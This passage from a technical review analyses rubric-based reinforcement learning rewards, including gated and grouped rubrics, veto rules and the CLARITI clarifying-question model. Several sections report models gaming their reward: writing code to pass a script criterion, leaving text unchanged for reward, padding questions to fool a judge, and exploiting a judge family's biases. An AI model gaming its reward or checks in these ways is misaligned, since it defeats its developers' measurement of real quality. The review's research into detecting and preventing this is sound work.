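The researchers checked whether something other than the sum had caused the decline. Length didn't explain it, because halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. The choice of evaluator didn't explain it either, because GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as the main evaluator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing duplicates left appropriateness at 25.3.

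A penalty for drifting from the original model (a KL penalty) protected appropriateness, but mostly by preventing the model from learning. With a coefficient of 0.04, appropriateness was 49.3 but coverage was only 28.4. With 0.01, appropriateness was 27.9. CLARITI uses a coefficient of 0.05 in a different training setup, so it isn't directly comparable, but its penalty may prevent the worst trade-offs and also limit how much the generator improves.

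The training data did not cause the harm, because a model trained to imitate example answers from the same collection reached an appropriateness of 66.3, well above the untrained model. It also scored 35.1 on coverage, as high as any reinforcement learning method in the study, which weakens the case for those methods. However, the 8-billion-parameter version lost 12 points on a test of graduate-level science. Each example was the best of six answers according to the rubric, so the rubric was useful for selecting answers even though using it as a reward did harm. In 2019, Hosking and Riedel had also suggested using their question scores for selection.

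### Criteria that have to hold together

The study's own method, ProRubric, sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it:

$$g_k = \prod_{i \text{ in group } k} q_i, \qquad R = \frac{W_1 g_1 + W_2 g_2 + \dots + W_K g_K}{W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_K}$$

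Here qᵢ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise, so $g_k$ is 1 only if the answer meets all of group k. $W_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in that group, and K is the number of groups. If the model complies with each criterion independently with probability pᵢ, the expected reward rises with pᵢ at the rate

$$\frac{W_k}{W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_K} \times \big(\text{product of } p_j \text{ over the other criteria in group } k\big)$$

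Under the grouped rule, the reward gained by improving on one criterion is proportional to the chance that the answer meets the others in its group. Suppose a rubric has two groups of three equally weighted criteria. In one group, the model makes the right emergency decision 20% of the time and meets each of two easy criteria 90% of the time. Under a plain sum, raising any of these probabilities by 10 percentage points adds 0.017 to the expected reward. Under the grouped rule, the model gains more from improving the emergency decision, where the same increase adds 0.041, than from improving an easy criterion, where it adds 0.009.

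ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as presenting an emergency as non-urgent. To separate the effect of grouping from the effect of rewriting, the researchers also tested groups of the original criteria, word for word. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
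|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score from 1 to 10 recovered nearly 40%, as much as ProRubric did. Partial credit for each group also worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. These results are good evidence against adding up many separately scored criteria, but they don't show that strict gates are the best alternative, and the researchers don't claim that they are.

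The success of the single overall score raises doubts about splitting rewards into parts. The judge was still given the detailed list, so this method differs from simply asking a judge how good an answer is. A developer who used it for clarifying questions would no longer be able to see which property was lagging.

Putting all the requirements in one group prevents any trading between them, but it made learning harder. In about two-thirds of the sampled groups of rollouts, every rollout got the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal.

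### What grouping left unsolved

ProRubric's appropriateness of 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. One reason is that it adds the groups' scores together. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric sorted 32 criteria into four groups with a total weight of 233. The group for recognizing an emergency had a weight of 59, so an answer that failed it could still earn up to 75% of the reward. CLARITI also gives set C 75% of the reward, despite the set's unanswerable questions.

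Another reason may be that the rubrics lacked an important criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had reported a similar decline and attributed it to rubrics that omitted important failures. The ProRubric experiments partly support this explanation. Adding one criterion to the plain sum, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping achieved. Adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1. But this criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. CLARITI's four scores don't measure how much of the missing information a set of questions recovers, and adding gates to those scores would not change that.

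The researchers also measured appropriateness in other fields, using four general criteria, and found that the plain sum's effect varied. In writing, the sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points, compared with 24.3 for ProRubric. In science, the sum lowered it by 11.2 points and ProRubric lowered it by 3.7.

On ResearchQA, which tests how fully an answer covers the research on a topic, the sum outscored ProRubric, 62.9 to 61.1 for the smaller model and 65.8 to 64.9 for the larger one. ProRubric tended to leave out niche items that the model trained with the sum listed. The sum also scored slightly higher on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, at 44.7 to 43.9 for the smaller model, but the difference varied by several points in both directions between training runs.

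Letting a high score on one requirement make up for a low score on another does little harm when each extra item has some value of its own, as in a research summary. Clarifying questions are more like the medical cases, because an unanswerable question is useless to the coding agent, however relevant it is.

### Gates on essential criteria

A developer can also gate only the criteria that matter most. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (May 2026) cancels the reward if an answer fails an essential criterion. This rule was part of a system for training a 30-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, the full system raised the average over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2 on three sets of training data. Because the whole reward changed at once, including the rubric and the way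 the judge worked, these results don't show how much the gate contributed.

The system rescales each criterion's scores within the group of rollouts before applying the gate, so that it can keep learning when every rollout fails. Suppose three answers score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on an essential criterion and the threshold is 0.5. The rescaled scores are 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and the gate treats 0.5 as partly meeting the criterion. The third answer can therefore pass if it fully meets the other essential criteria. In CLARITI, a similar rule would let through the least redundant of eight poor question sets. GRPO would then have a set to reinforce, but passing the gate would no longer mean that the set met a fixed standard.

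### Rejecting a whole group of rollouts

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rubric out of the reward. The main reward measures how probable the model's reasoning makes a known good answer. The rubric only determines which groups of rollouts are used in training. A group is used only if at least one rollout meets each yes/no criterion and every rollout in the top quarter by main reward meets at least 60% of the criteria.

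They tested this on revising paragraphs of scientific papers and on medical questions, and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's output to the untrained model's:

| Training | Paragraph revision | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Main reward plus rubric score | 54.6% | 52.1% |
| Main reward with rubric gate | 61.6% | 56.1% |
| Main reward with gate and a filter for uninformative inputs | 63.7% | 57.6% |

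Without a gate, the model sometimes learned to leave the paragraph unchanged, which still earned a high reward. Adding the rubric score to the reward didn't prevent this, but the gate did. Xu and colleagues compare the second row with the last, which exaggerates the gate's advantage because the last row includes the extra filter. Even the second and third rows differ in more than whether they use a gate. The gate used yes/no criteria that the model's starting version wrote and checked, while the added score used graded criteria from GPT-5 and a GPT-4o judge.

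This kind of gate doesn't change how rollouts rank within a group, so it can keep the generator from learning bad behavior but can't teach it good behavior instead. Suppose sets A, B and C are the rollouts for one bug report, and CLARITI's average gives A and C the highest rewards. A gate that required the best-scoring sets to have mostly answerable questions would reject the whole group. The generator would learn nothing from that report, which is better than learning to write more sets like C.

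### Vetoes for tricks that have already appeared

The gates described so far require developers to decide in advance which requirements are essential. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead adds gates during training. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring rollout with a reference answer from GPT-4.1 and looks for criteria that the rollout met only on a technicality. In one case, a user wanted a sports broadcast script, the rubric required only that the output be a script, and the model wrote Python code. The judge can then rewrite the criterion or add a veto, which sets the reward to zero for any answer that exploits the same loophole.

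Li and colleagues also trained a model with these new constraints averaged into the reward instead of used as vetoes. With vetoes, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, and 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of following instructions. With averaging, the scores were 3.4 and 80.8. Each run generated its own constraints as it went, so the two models weren't trained on exactly the same ones, but this is still one of the more direct comparisons between a gate and a sum.

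Vetoes also magnify the judge's mistakes. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about tricks when it had reference answers, but only 67.1% when it didn't. The model trained with vetoes when the judge had no reference answers scored 77.4 on InfoBench, lower than the 81.2 it reached with an ordinary rubric and no vetoes.

A developer could use vetoes to counter tricks in clarifying questions about a bug report, such as adding "and what error do you see?" to an unrelated question. The reference could be a set of questions that an experienced programmer wrote for the same report.

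### When hard gates did worse than a sum

The main evidence against strict gates comes from *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (June 2026). An answer should get little credit for using evidence well if its facts are wrong, for example, so its graph-based method, GEAR, reduces the dependent criterion's score gradually:

$$a_i = s_i \prod_{j} \big[\,1 - (1 - a_j)(1 - \lambda_{ij})\,\big]$$

Here sᵢ is the judge's score for criterion i and aᵢ is the adjusted score. The product covers each criterion j that criterion i depends on, and aⱼ is the adjusted score for criterion j. The constant λ is the share of credit that criterion i keeps if criterion j fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if criterion i applies only when criterion j holds.

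Suppose the judge gives a clarifying question 0.9 for answerability but only 0.3 for non-redundancy, and the dependency is strong (0.8). The adjusted answerability score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.40. Answerability would contribute the full 0.9 in a plain sum and nothing under a hard gate.

The researchers trained two models with each rule, using the same rubrics and judge. These are the average scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

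| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates on the same graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people also preferred GEAR to the sum 73% of the time, excluding ties.

Hard gates stopped nearly all the undeserved credit, but they also removed most of the deserved credit. When human annotators agreed that an answer met a dependency, the gates kept only 23% of the dependent criterion's credit, while GEAR kept 65%. That loss is surprisingly large, since 70% of dependent criteria relied on just one other. The training judge was a small model, Qwen3-8B, and a single mistake early in a chain of dependencies could cancel the credit for everything after it. CLARITI has a larger judge and only two gates, each of which allows up to half of the questions to fail, so it should lose much less deserved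 credit.

The graph had to be right, too. With randomly rearranged dependencies, GEAR scored slightly below the plain sum on the medical benchmark.

The researchers got part of the benefit without a new formula. When they wrote each dependency into the text of the criterion and kept the plain sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. CLARITI's developers could similarly tell the judge to count a question as answerable only if the complete report answers it and the visible report doesn't. A question about the exit code would then get no credit for answerability.

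### Gates still depend on the judge

A gate can withhold credit only for failures that the judge detects. Mahmoud and colleagues used three stronger judges to recheck criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied during training. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

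Their reward was a weighted sum, but one error they found is especially relevant to gates. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. ProRubric's judge has the same task, because it gives one verdict per group of criteria instead of checking each one separately. Separate checks would avoid the problem, but in a large group their errors would often deny credit to a perfect answer.

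The same weakness could affect clarifying questions. "Can you share the stack trace and the internal state of the cache manager?" is only half answerable, but a judge might accept it as a whole.

ProRubric shows that a model can satisfy grouped criteria without giving better advice. The trained model's answers met most of the groups, but they were less appropriate than the untrained model's and still about three times as long.

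A judge from the same family as the training judge made this problem look much smaller. It measured an 8.2-point loss of appropriateness under the plain sum, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured 28.1. It also scored ProRubric at 75.9, close to the untrained model's 78.0, so a developer who relied on it might have concluded that grouping had almost solved the problem. The model had apparently learned to produce output that this family of judges favors. The share of the physicians' criteria that this judge accepted but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% after training on the plain sum. CLARITI's evaluation avoids this bias by using a judge from another developer.

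Models don't exploit every weakness in a judge during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced a way to study this by planting known biases in judges. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, models in such experiments began to exploit six of the eight planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. A short training run may therefore end before the model starts exploiting a weakness.

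*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out criteria at random during training to try to make weaknesses harder to exploit. Doing this with CLARITI's non-redundancy check would be risky, because redundant questions would earn full credit for answerability whenever the check was left out.

Developers can look for weaknesses in the judge by testing it on outputs designed to fool it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* tested several versions of its judge this way. All were about 95% accurate on ordinary answers, but they differed on deliberately deceptive ones. The version that wasn't given the correct answer gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time, and a version that was given it did so 22.4% of the time.

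## Did the four-part reward produce better clarifying questions?

The coding agent fixed many more bugs after CLARITI asked its questions, about as many as it fixed with GPT-5's help. The evidence for which parts of the reward were responsible is weaker, and the experiment didn't test the gates.

### Training and testing

CLARITI started as Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model. Its training data came from SWE-Gym Raw, a collection of real software issues. DeepSeek-V3 turned these into incomplete reports with matching questions, dropping any question that named something found only in the complete report, because CLARITI would be given only the incomplete one. CLARITI was first trained to imitate 3,000 of these examples. It was then trained with GRPO on 1,000 other reports, generating eight question sets for each, which Qwen3-32B judged. Over 200 training steps, its average reward rose from about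 0.2 to 0.6.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested the models on 250 incomplete bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, whose software projects don't appear in the training data. Each model asked its questions once, before the repair began. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the complete report, much as in the benchmark from *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). A coding agent built on Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model, then received the incomplete report and the answers. A repair succeeded if it passed all the project's tests. GPT-5 also judged the questions.

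| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Answerability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 0.339 | 0.576 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 0.369 | 0.580 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 0.373 | 0.622 |
| None, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 | – | – |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues emphasize that CLARITI reaches 88% of the success rate with the complete report. That figure is flattering, because the agent reaches 54% of the same rate without any questions. It is more informative to ask how much of the gap between the incomplete and complete reports the questions close:

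$$\frac{36.8 - 22.4}{41.6 - 22.4} = 0.75$$

By this measure, CLARITI closes 75% of the gap, GPT-5 69% and GPT-5 nano 38%. CLARITI's result is still strong for a model with 8 billion parameters.

### Is CLARITI as good as GPT-5?

The agent fixed 92 bugs with CLARITI's questions and 89 with GPT-5's. A lead of three bugs could easily be chance, because coding agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times each on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 1.5 percentage points. With half as many bugs, it would be larger by a factor of √2, and the difference between two runs varies more than a single run by another factor of √2:

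$$1.5 \times \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2} = 3.0 \text{ points}$$

If CLARITI's agent is about as erratic, its 14.4-point lead over asking nothing is nearly five times this standard deviation, so it is almost certainly real. Its 1.2-point lead over GPT-5 is less than half of one standard deviation. CLARITI could be anywhere from about five points worse than GPT-5 to about seven points better, so it is reasonable to say that it roughly matches GPT-5.

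The difference in the number of questions is too large to be chance, but the comparison may not be quite fair. GPT-5 was told to ask "a limited number" of questions but given no maximum, while CLARITI's training limited each output to 256 tokens. GPT-5 might have done just as well if told to ask only its three best questions. This is more plausible because Vijayvargiya and colleagues had found that extra questions from GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano did little to help the agent succeed. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

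In another way, the count understates CLARITI's advantage. Many of GPT-5's numbered questions contain several requests, so answering five of them could take much more than 1.7 times the effort of answering three of CLARITI's.

### Training without parts of the reward

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested the model before reinforcement learning and trained two versions, each with one check removed. The last column below is the number of questions times the answerability score, which estimates how many answerable questions each version asked per report.

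| Version | Bugs fixed | Questions | Answerability | Relevance | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 0.382 | 0.583 | 0.57 |
| Without the answerability check | 24.4% | 2.5 | 0.341 | 0.613 | 0.85 |
| Without the relevance check | 32.0% | 2.2 | 0.390 | 0.596 | 0.86 |
| All four checks | 36.8% | 3.0 | 0.373 | 0.622 | 1.12 |

(One figure is slightly odd. On 250 bugs, 24.2% would be 60.5 successes. It would fit 60 out of 248, so perhaps two runs failed, but the difference is too small to matter.)

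Reinforcement learning added 12.6 points to the success rate, about four times the estimated noise. This is the best evidence that the model learned something useful from the reward. However, Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't train a model with a single overall quality score for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from splitting the reward into parts.

Surprisingly, the full model scored 0.373 on answerability, slightly less than before reinforcement learning, so more than 60% of its questions still failed the test. The version without the relevance check scored 0.390 but fixed fewer bugs. A higher share of answerable questions therefore doesn't explain the full model's success.

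One explanation is that the number of questions also matters. During reinforcement learning, the model increased from 1.5 to 3.0 questions per report while the share that were answerable stayed nearly constant, so it asked about twice as many answerable questions. Keeping that share steady may be an achievement, since it fell for GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano as they asked more questions.

#### Do unanswerable questions do harm?

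Removing the answerability check lowered the success rate from 36.8% (92 bugs) to 24.4% (61 bugs). Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions "actively degrade performance" by filling the agent's input with useless material.

The results don't support this explanation. The version without the check did slightly better than asking nothing, at 24.4% against 22.4%, so there is no sign that its questions did net harm. It also asked fewer questions without usable answers than the full model did, about 1.65 per report compared with 1.88. If such questions were so damaging, GPT-5 should have done worst, since it asked about 3.2 of them per report, but it still helped the agent fix 35.6% of the bugs.

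The published scores also don't explain why the answerability check made such a difference. Without it, answerability fell by only 0.032, which is within the sampling error for several hundred questions. The version without the answerability check asked almost as many answerable questions per report as the version without the relevance check (0.85 and 0.86), and it scored higher on relevance. Yet the agent fixed 19 fewer bugs when it used questions from the version without the answerability check.

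The answers may have differed in ways that neither score measures. For example, a question about an error counts as answerable whether the reply is a full stack trace or one vague sentence. Deleting the unanswered questions from the agent's input and running it again would test the paper's explanation directly. If those questions hurt the agent's performance, its success rate should rise.

Variation between training runs is another possible cause, since training the same way twice can produce noticeably different models. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report one result for each version and don't mention repeating the training. *CLEAT* (2026), a later paper on training models to ask for clarification, gives results over three training runs. One method's score for recovering missing instructions had a standard deviation of 7.0 points, although on two other measures it was only 0.5 and 1.5. Such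 variation could explain part of the 12-point drop, but probably not all of it.

#### The relevance check

Without the relevance check, the agent fixed 12 fewer bugs. The difference is 4.8 points, or 1.6 times the estimated noise, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine. The check may well help, but this result doesn't "validate" the category weights, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues claim it does. Even if the effect is real, it could come just from giving irrelevant questions low scores. Testing the weights would require a version that gives every relevant category the same weight.

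The relevance score rose from 0.596 to 0.622, but this is even weaker evidence. The score uses the same kind of category weights as the reward, so the rise mainly shows that the model learned what it was trained to do.

#### Missing comparisons

After supervised training, the model still asked redundant questions and relied on stock ones. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues give no test results for versions trained without the non-redundancy check or the diversity check, and they don't report the final models' scores for either property.

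The researchers also didn't train a model on the plain average of the four scores, without gates. That comparison would show whether the gates, the most distinctive part of CLARITI's design, improve the questions. Without it, we can't tell whether any benefit comes from the gates or from the four checks themselves.

An experiment with GPT-5-mini provides some indirect evidence for the non-redundancy check. When Fang and colleagues stopped CONTRA from rejecting programming questions that the request had already answered, the share of questions worth asking fell from 36.2% to 26.5%, and F1 fell from 35.4% to 29.1%. Removing the relevance filter had a smaller effect, lowering the share to 31.3% and F1 to 32.5%. CONTRA selects questions after a model has written them, so the results show that redundant questions are common and worth removing, but not that a training reward is the best way to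 remove them.

### The order in which the scores improved

Non-redundancy improved first, then diversity, and then answerability and relevance rose gradually. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that the gates act as a curriculum, with the model learning simple requirements before hard ones. Answerability would come late because the generator has to predict what is outside the text it can see.

The explanation is reasonable, but the gates would produce a similar order even if all four properties were equally easy to learn. A set that fails the first gate gets no score for answerability or relevance. If the training curves count those missing scores as zero, the answerability and relevance curves can't rise much until more sets pass. The generator also gets no reward for improving answerability in a rejected set, so it has little chance to learn to do so earlier.

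A developer could separate these effects by scoring every set on all four properties but using the later scores only for monitoring. If answerability still improved last among sets that had always passed the gates, it is probably harder to learn. A run without gates would show whether the supposed curriculum speeds up training.

### More questions about errors

The clearest change was in what CLARITI asked about. The table lists the categories from most to least valuable, by the weights in the paper's main text.

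| Category | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 | CLARITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 6.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 29.9% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | 11.8% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Reproduction steps | 24.7% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behavior | 24.1% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 3.4% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

CLARITI asked roughly 0.79 questions about errors per report, compared with 0.52 for GPT-5, so its higher share of such questions isn't just a result of asking fewer questions in total.

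Below the top category, CLARITI's questions match the weights poorly. Vijayvargiya and colleagues list implementation details among the "lower-impact categories" that CLARITI asks about less often, but implementation details rank second in their analysis. External references rank last, and CLARITI asks about them more than either GPT model does. The remaining 3.4% of CLARITI's questions aren't in any category, probably because the judge marked them irrelevant.

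The drop in questions about implementation could be sensible, because users often can't answer them. It may also reflect a limit of CLARITI, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge is worse than GPT-5 at working out which parts of the code a symptom points to. CLARITI can detect a missing error message more easily than an unresolved design decision.

The paper also reports that without the relevance check, questions cluster around external references and expected behavior, but it doesn't publish the categories for that version. This makes it hard to tell how much of the shift toward errors came from the relevance check and how much from the other three.

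### Three examples

In one test case, the incomplete report described unwanted spaces in PDF files made with Sphinx, the documentation tool. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, a short example that reproduced the problem, and the relevant software versions. The judge marked all three as answerable.

GPT-5 asked four questions, three of them answerable. The fourth asked for a minimal project and the intermediate file Sphinx generates, and whether the spaces in that file were explicit or came from "TeX glue", the stretchable spacing that the typesetting program inserts. Few people reporting a formatting problem would know where the spaces came from. GPT-5 nano also asked four questions, one of which covered the build commands, the use of a Makefile, the sequence of file conversions and any custom scripts. CLARITI's questions would clearly be easier to answer.

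But they might not be more useful to the agent. The simulated user answers from a written report, so it could describe the faulty output but probably couldn't supply a new screenshot. The paper doesn't report whether the agent fixed this bug with any of the three sets of questions.

In the second example, Django, a web framework, displayed years without the expected leading zeros. CLARITI asked for a demonstration of the inconsistency and asked which components it affected. GPT-5 nano asked about the whole formatting convention, including how to write years before the common era and years after 9999. Some of those details would matter for a thorough fix, but the judge marked only one of GPT-5 nano's three questions as answerable.

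In the third example, the Matplotlib bug, CLARITI asked nothing and GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions. The judge marked two of GPT-5 nano's three questions as redundant. Asking nothing saved the user some effort but may not have been the best choice, since a real user could probably have answered some of the rejected questions. The paper doesn't report how often CLARITI asked nothing, or how often it did so when a useful question was available.

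The examples flatter CLARITI. The judge marked all five of its questions in them as answerable, compared with 37% across the test.

### One round of questions before the work begins

A developer fixing a bug often learns what to ask only after reading the code or trying a repair. CLARITI has to ask all its questions before the agent opens a file, and it can't follow up on a vague reply. Vijayvargiya and colleagues chose this design to separate the quality of the questions from the agent's programming skill, which makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic.

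*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) tested the alternative on the 500 issues from which CLARITI's test reports were drawn. Its agents started with a short request and could message a simulated user at any time. With GPT-5-mini, an ordinary coding agent fixed 34.3% of the bugs, and one designed to interact with the user fixed 54.2%. A third agent kept a list of the facts it needed, such as the expected behavior and the steps to reproduce the bug, and asked about those still marked unknown. It fixed 58.8%.

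The best agent for each model also sent the most messages seeking information, which seems to favor longer exchanges than CLARITI's. But the agents' instructions also differed. With GPT-5, the agent that kept a list fixed more bugs than the other interactive agent (58.0% against 54.6%) in fewer turns. King and Flanigan attribute some of GPT-5's failures to too many unnecessary questions and others to a missed follow-up. A reward for one round of questions can discourage unnecessary questions but can't correct missed follow-ups.

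### Simulated users, one agent and one domain

The simulated user probably inflates the success rates. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* scored language models on how closely they resembled real customers. GPT-5 scored 72.4 out of 100, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulated customers were so cooperative that agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, replacing the model that played the user changed an agent's success rate by up to nine points, almost twice the apparent effect of CLARITI's relevance check.

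All the question generators in CLARITI's test questioned the same simulated user, so their ranking may be more reliable than their success rates. Real users might widen CLARITI's lead, since people in a hurry are more likely to answer three simple questions than five complicated ones. But real users might also answer some of the diagnostic requests that CLARITI's reward discouraged, which would help GPT-5.

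The results also depend on one coding agent, which fixed fewer than half of the bugs even with complete information. A stronger agent might find some of the missing facts in the code, which would make questions less valuable, but it might also make better use of the answers. Running a second agent on the stored questions and answers would test, without new training, whether CLARITI still matches GPT-5.

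Every report in the test was missing information, so the experiment doesn't show whether CLARITI avoids asking questions when a report is complete. Existing systems differ greatly in this respect. When Fang and colleagues gave 80 complete programming tasks to two coding systems running the same model, OpenHands asked at least one unnecessary question on 32.5% of them, and Claude Code on 5.0%.

All the evidence for CLARITI comes from software bugs, where tests clearly show whether the final result is correct. Vijayvargiya and colleagues expect their method to work in other fields, but the categories and their weights would have to be worked out again for each one.

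### Later work

Vijayvargiya and colleagues presented CLARITI at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, with the same main results. Their code and data are public, but nobody seems to have replicated the experiment. The paper on CONTRA cites CLARITI but leaves it out of its comparisons.

Repeating the agent runs would settle some of the open questions. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, reliably detecting a five-point difference takes about two runs per system on 500 bugs, so about four on CLARITI's 250. Four runs should be enough to confirm or reject the relevance check's apparent effect for these particular trained models. Detecting a one-point difference, close to CLARITI's lead over GPT-5, would take about 72 runs per system. That computation would be more useful for training the missing versions, starting with one that averages the four scores without gates.

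## Does a multi-part reward work for other kinds of questions?

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested CLARITI only on software bugs, but other groups have used multi-part rewards to train models that ask about factual claims, medical complaints, research papers and encyclopedia passages. Their models generally improved, but only the medical study directly compared dividing question quality into separate parts with treating it as a single quality.

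### Checking claims

Roy Dipta and colleagues trained their claim-checking model with a reward that is a plain sum of seven parts:

| Part | What earns it | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Questions, answers and verdict in the required order | Rule |
| Verdict | The correct final verdict | Rule |
| Question count | About as many questions as a reference set | Rule |
| Diversity | Questions that differ from one another | Embeddings |
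| Coverage | Answers from which a judge can reach the correct verdict | Judge |
| Necessity | Answers that the verdict depends on | Judge |
| Joint quality | Questions that are answerable, cover one point and get a faithful answer | Judge |

The question-count reward compares the number of questions, n, with the number in a reference set that GPT-5 mini wrote, n*:

$$R_{\text{count}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \left|\frac{n}{n^*} - 1\right|\right)$$

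If the reference set has three questions, asking three earns 1, asking two or four earns 0.67, and asking six or more earns nothing.

Roy Dipta and colleagues collected about 155,000 claims from 14 existing datasets and kept 5,464 after removing near-duplicates, claims that were easy for an existing fact-checker, and claims whose labels conflicted strongly with its verdicts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining claims with GRPO. The table gives balanced accuracy over supported and refuted claims, so guessing scores 50.

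| Model | Nine familiar datasets | Two unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 7B, verdict only | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| Untrained 7B, reasoning step by step | 83.3 | 68.5 |
| Trained 7B | 86.3 | 69.8 |
| Untrained 32B, prompted to ask sub-questions | 86.5 | 71.8 |

The trained model matches a model four times its size on familiar datasets but not on unfamiliar ones, where it beats step-by-step prompting by only 1.3 points. One of the two "unfamiliar" datasets, LLM-AggreFact, also appears in the paper's list of training sources, with 1,069 claims. So the other, CoverBench, which consists of complex claims about long documents, is the better test of new material.

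Roy Dipta and colleagues then retrained the model five times, leaving out one part of the reward each time:

| Part removed | Familiar average | Unfamiliar average | CoverBench alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 69.8 | 62.5 |
| Necessity | 86.2 | 65.0 | 53.9 |
| Coverage | 86.2 | 65.9 | 57.1 |
| Diversity | 85.7 | 66.6 | 58.2 |
| Joint quality | 85.6 | 67.8 | 61.5 |
| Question count | 86.2 | 68.1 | 60.9 |

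On familiar datasets, removing any single part of the reward lowered performance by at most 0.7 points. Choosing the 5,464 training claims at random lowered it by 1.5 points, so the choice of data mattered more there than any one part. On unfamiliar datasets, each removal lowered performance by 1.7 to 4.8 points, which Roy Dipta and colleagues take as evidence that the model needs all the parts to generalize.

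Another of their experiments casts doubt on that conclusion. They varied the share of training claims that were labeled with a correct verdict. With 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% labeled, the model scored 60.6, 58.1, 54.3, 54.4 and 62.5 on CoverBench. It is strange that the model did six points worse with seven times as many labels. Roy Dipta and colleagues suggest that the rewards for labeled and unlabeled claims interfere with each other on long documents. But they ran each version only once, because repeating the training would have cost too much, and CoverBench scores may vary by several points from one training run to the next. If so, much of the apparent benefit of the necessity reward could be chance.

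The experiment with few labels does show a practical advantage of splitting the reward. Three of the seven parts need the correct verdict, and a developer can replace or drop those while keeping the other four. For unlabeled claims, Roy Dipta and colleagues dropped the verdict reward and used a version of the necessity reward that needs no label. For coverage, they rewarded agreement with the majority of the eight rollouts. If six rollouts end in "supported" and two in "refuted", the six get the coverage reward even if "supported" is wrong. With labels for 10% of the claims, accuracy fell by less than two points on familiar datasets and barely changed on unfamiliar ones, where it was 69.7.

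One judge, Qwen3-32B, scores coverage, necessity and joint quality. The paper counts five judged rewards, perhaps by treating the three criteria within joint quality as separate rewards. Roy Dipta and colleagues argue that these rewards are hard to exploit because several judge calls have to agree, but calls to the same model are likely to share its mistakes. Such mistakes can't inflate the test results, which compare verdicts with known labels. But they could make the questions worse without affecting the verdicts, and accuracy figures would not show this.

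Training collapsed without the format reward or the verdict reward, so every version kept both. Roy Dipta and colleagues also don't report a run with only those two, which would show what the five parts about the questions add to a reward for correct verdicts.

### Clinical questions

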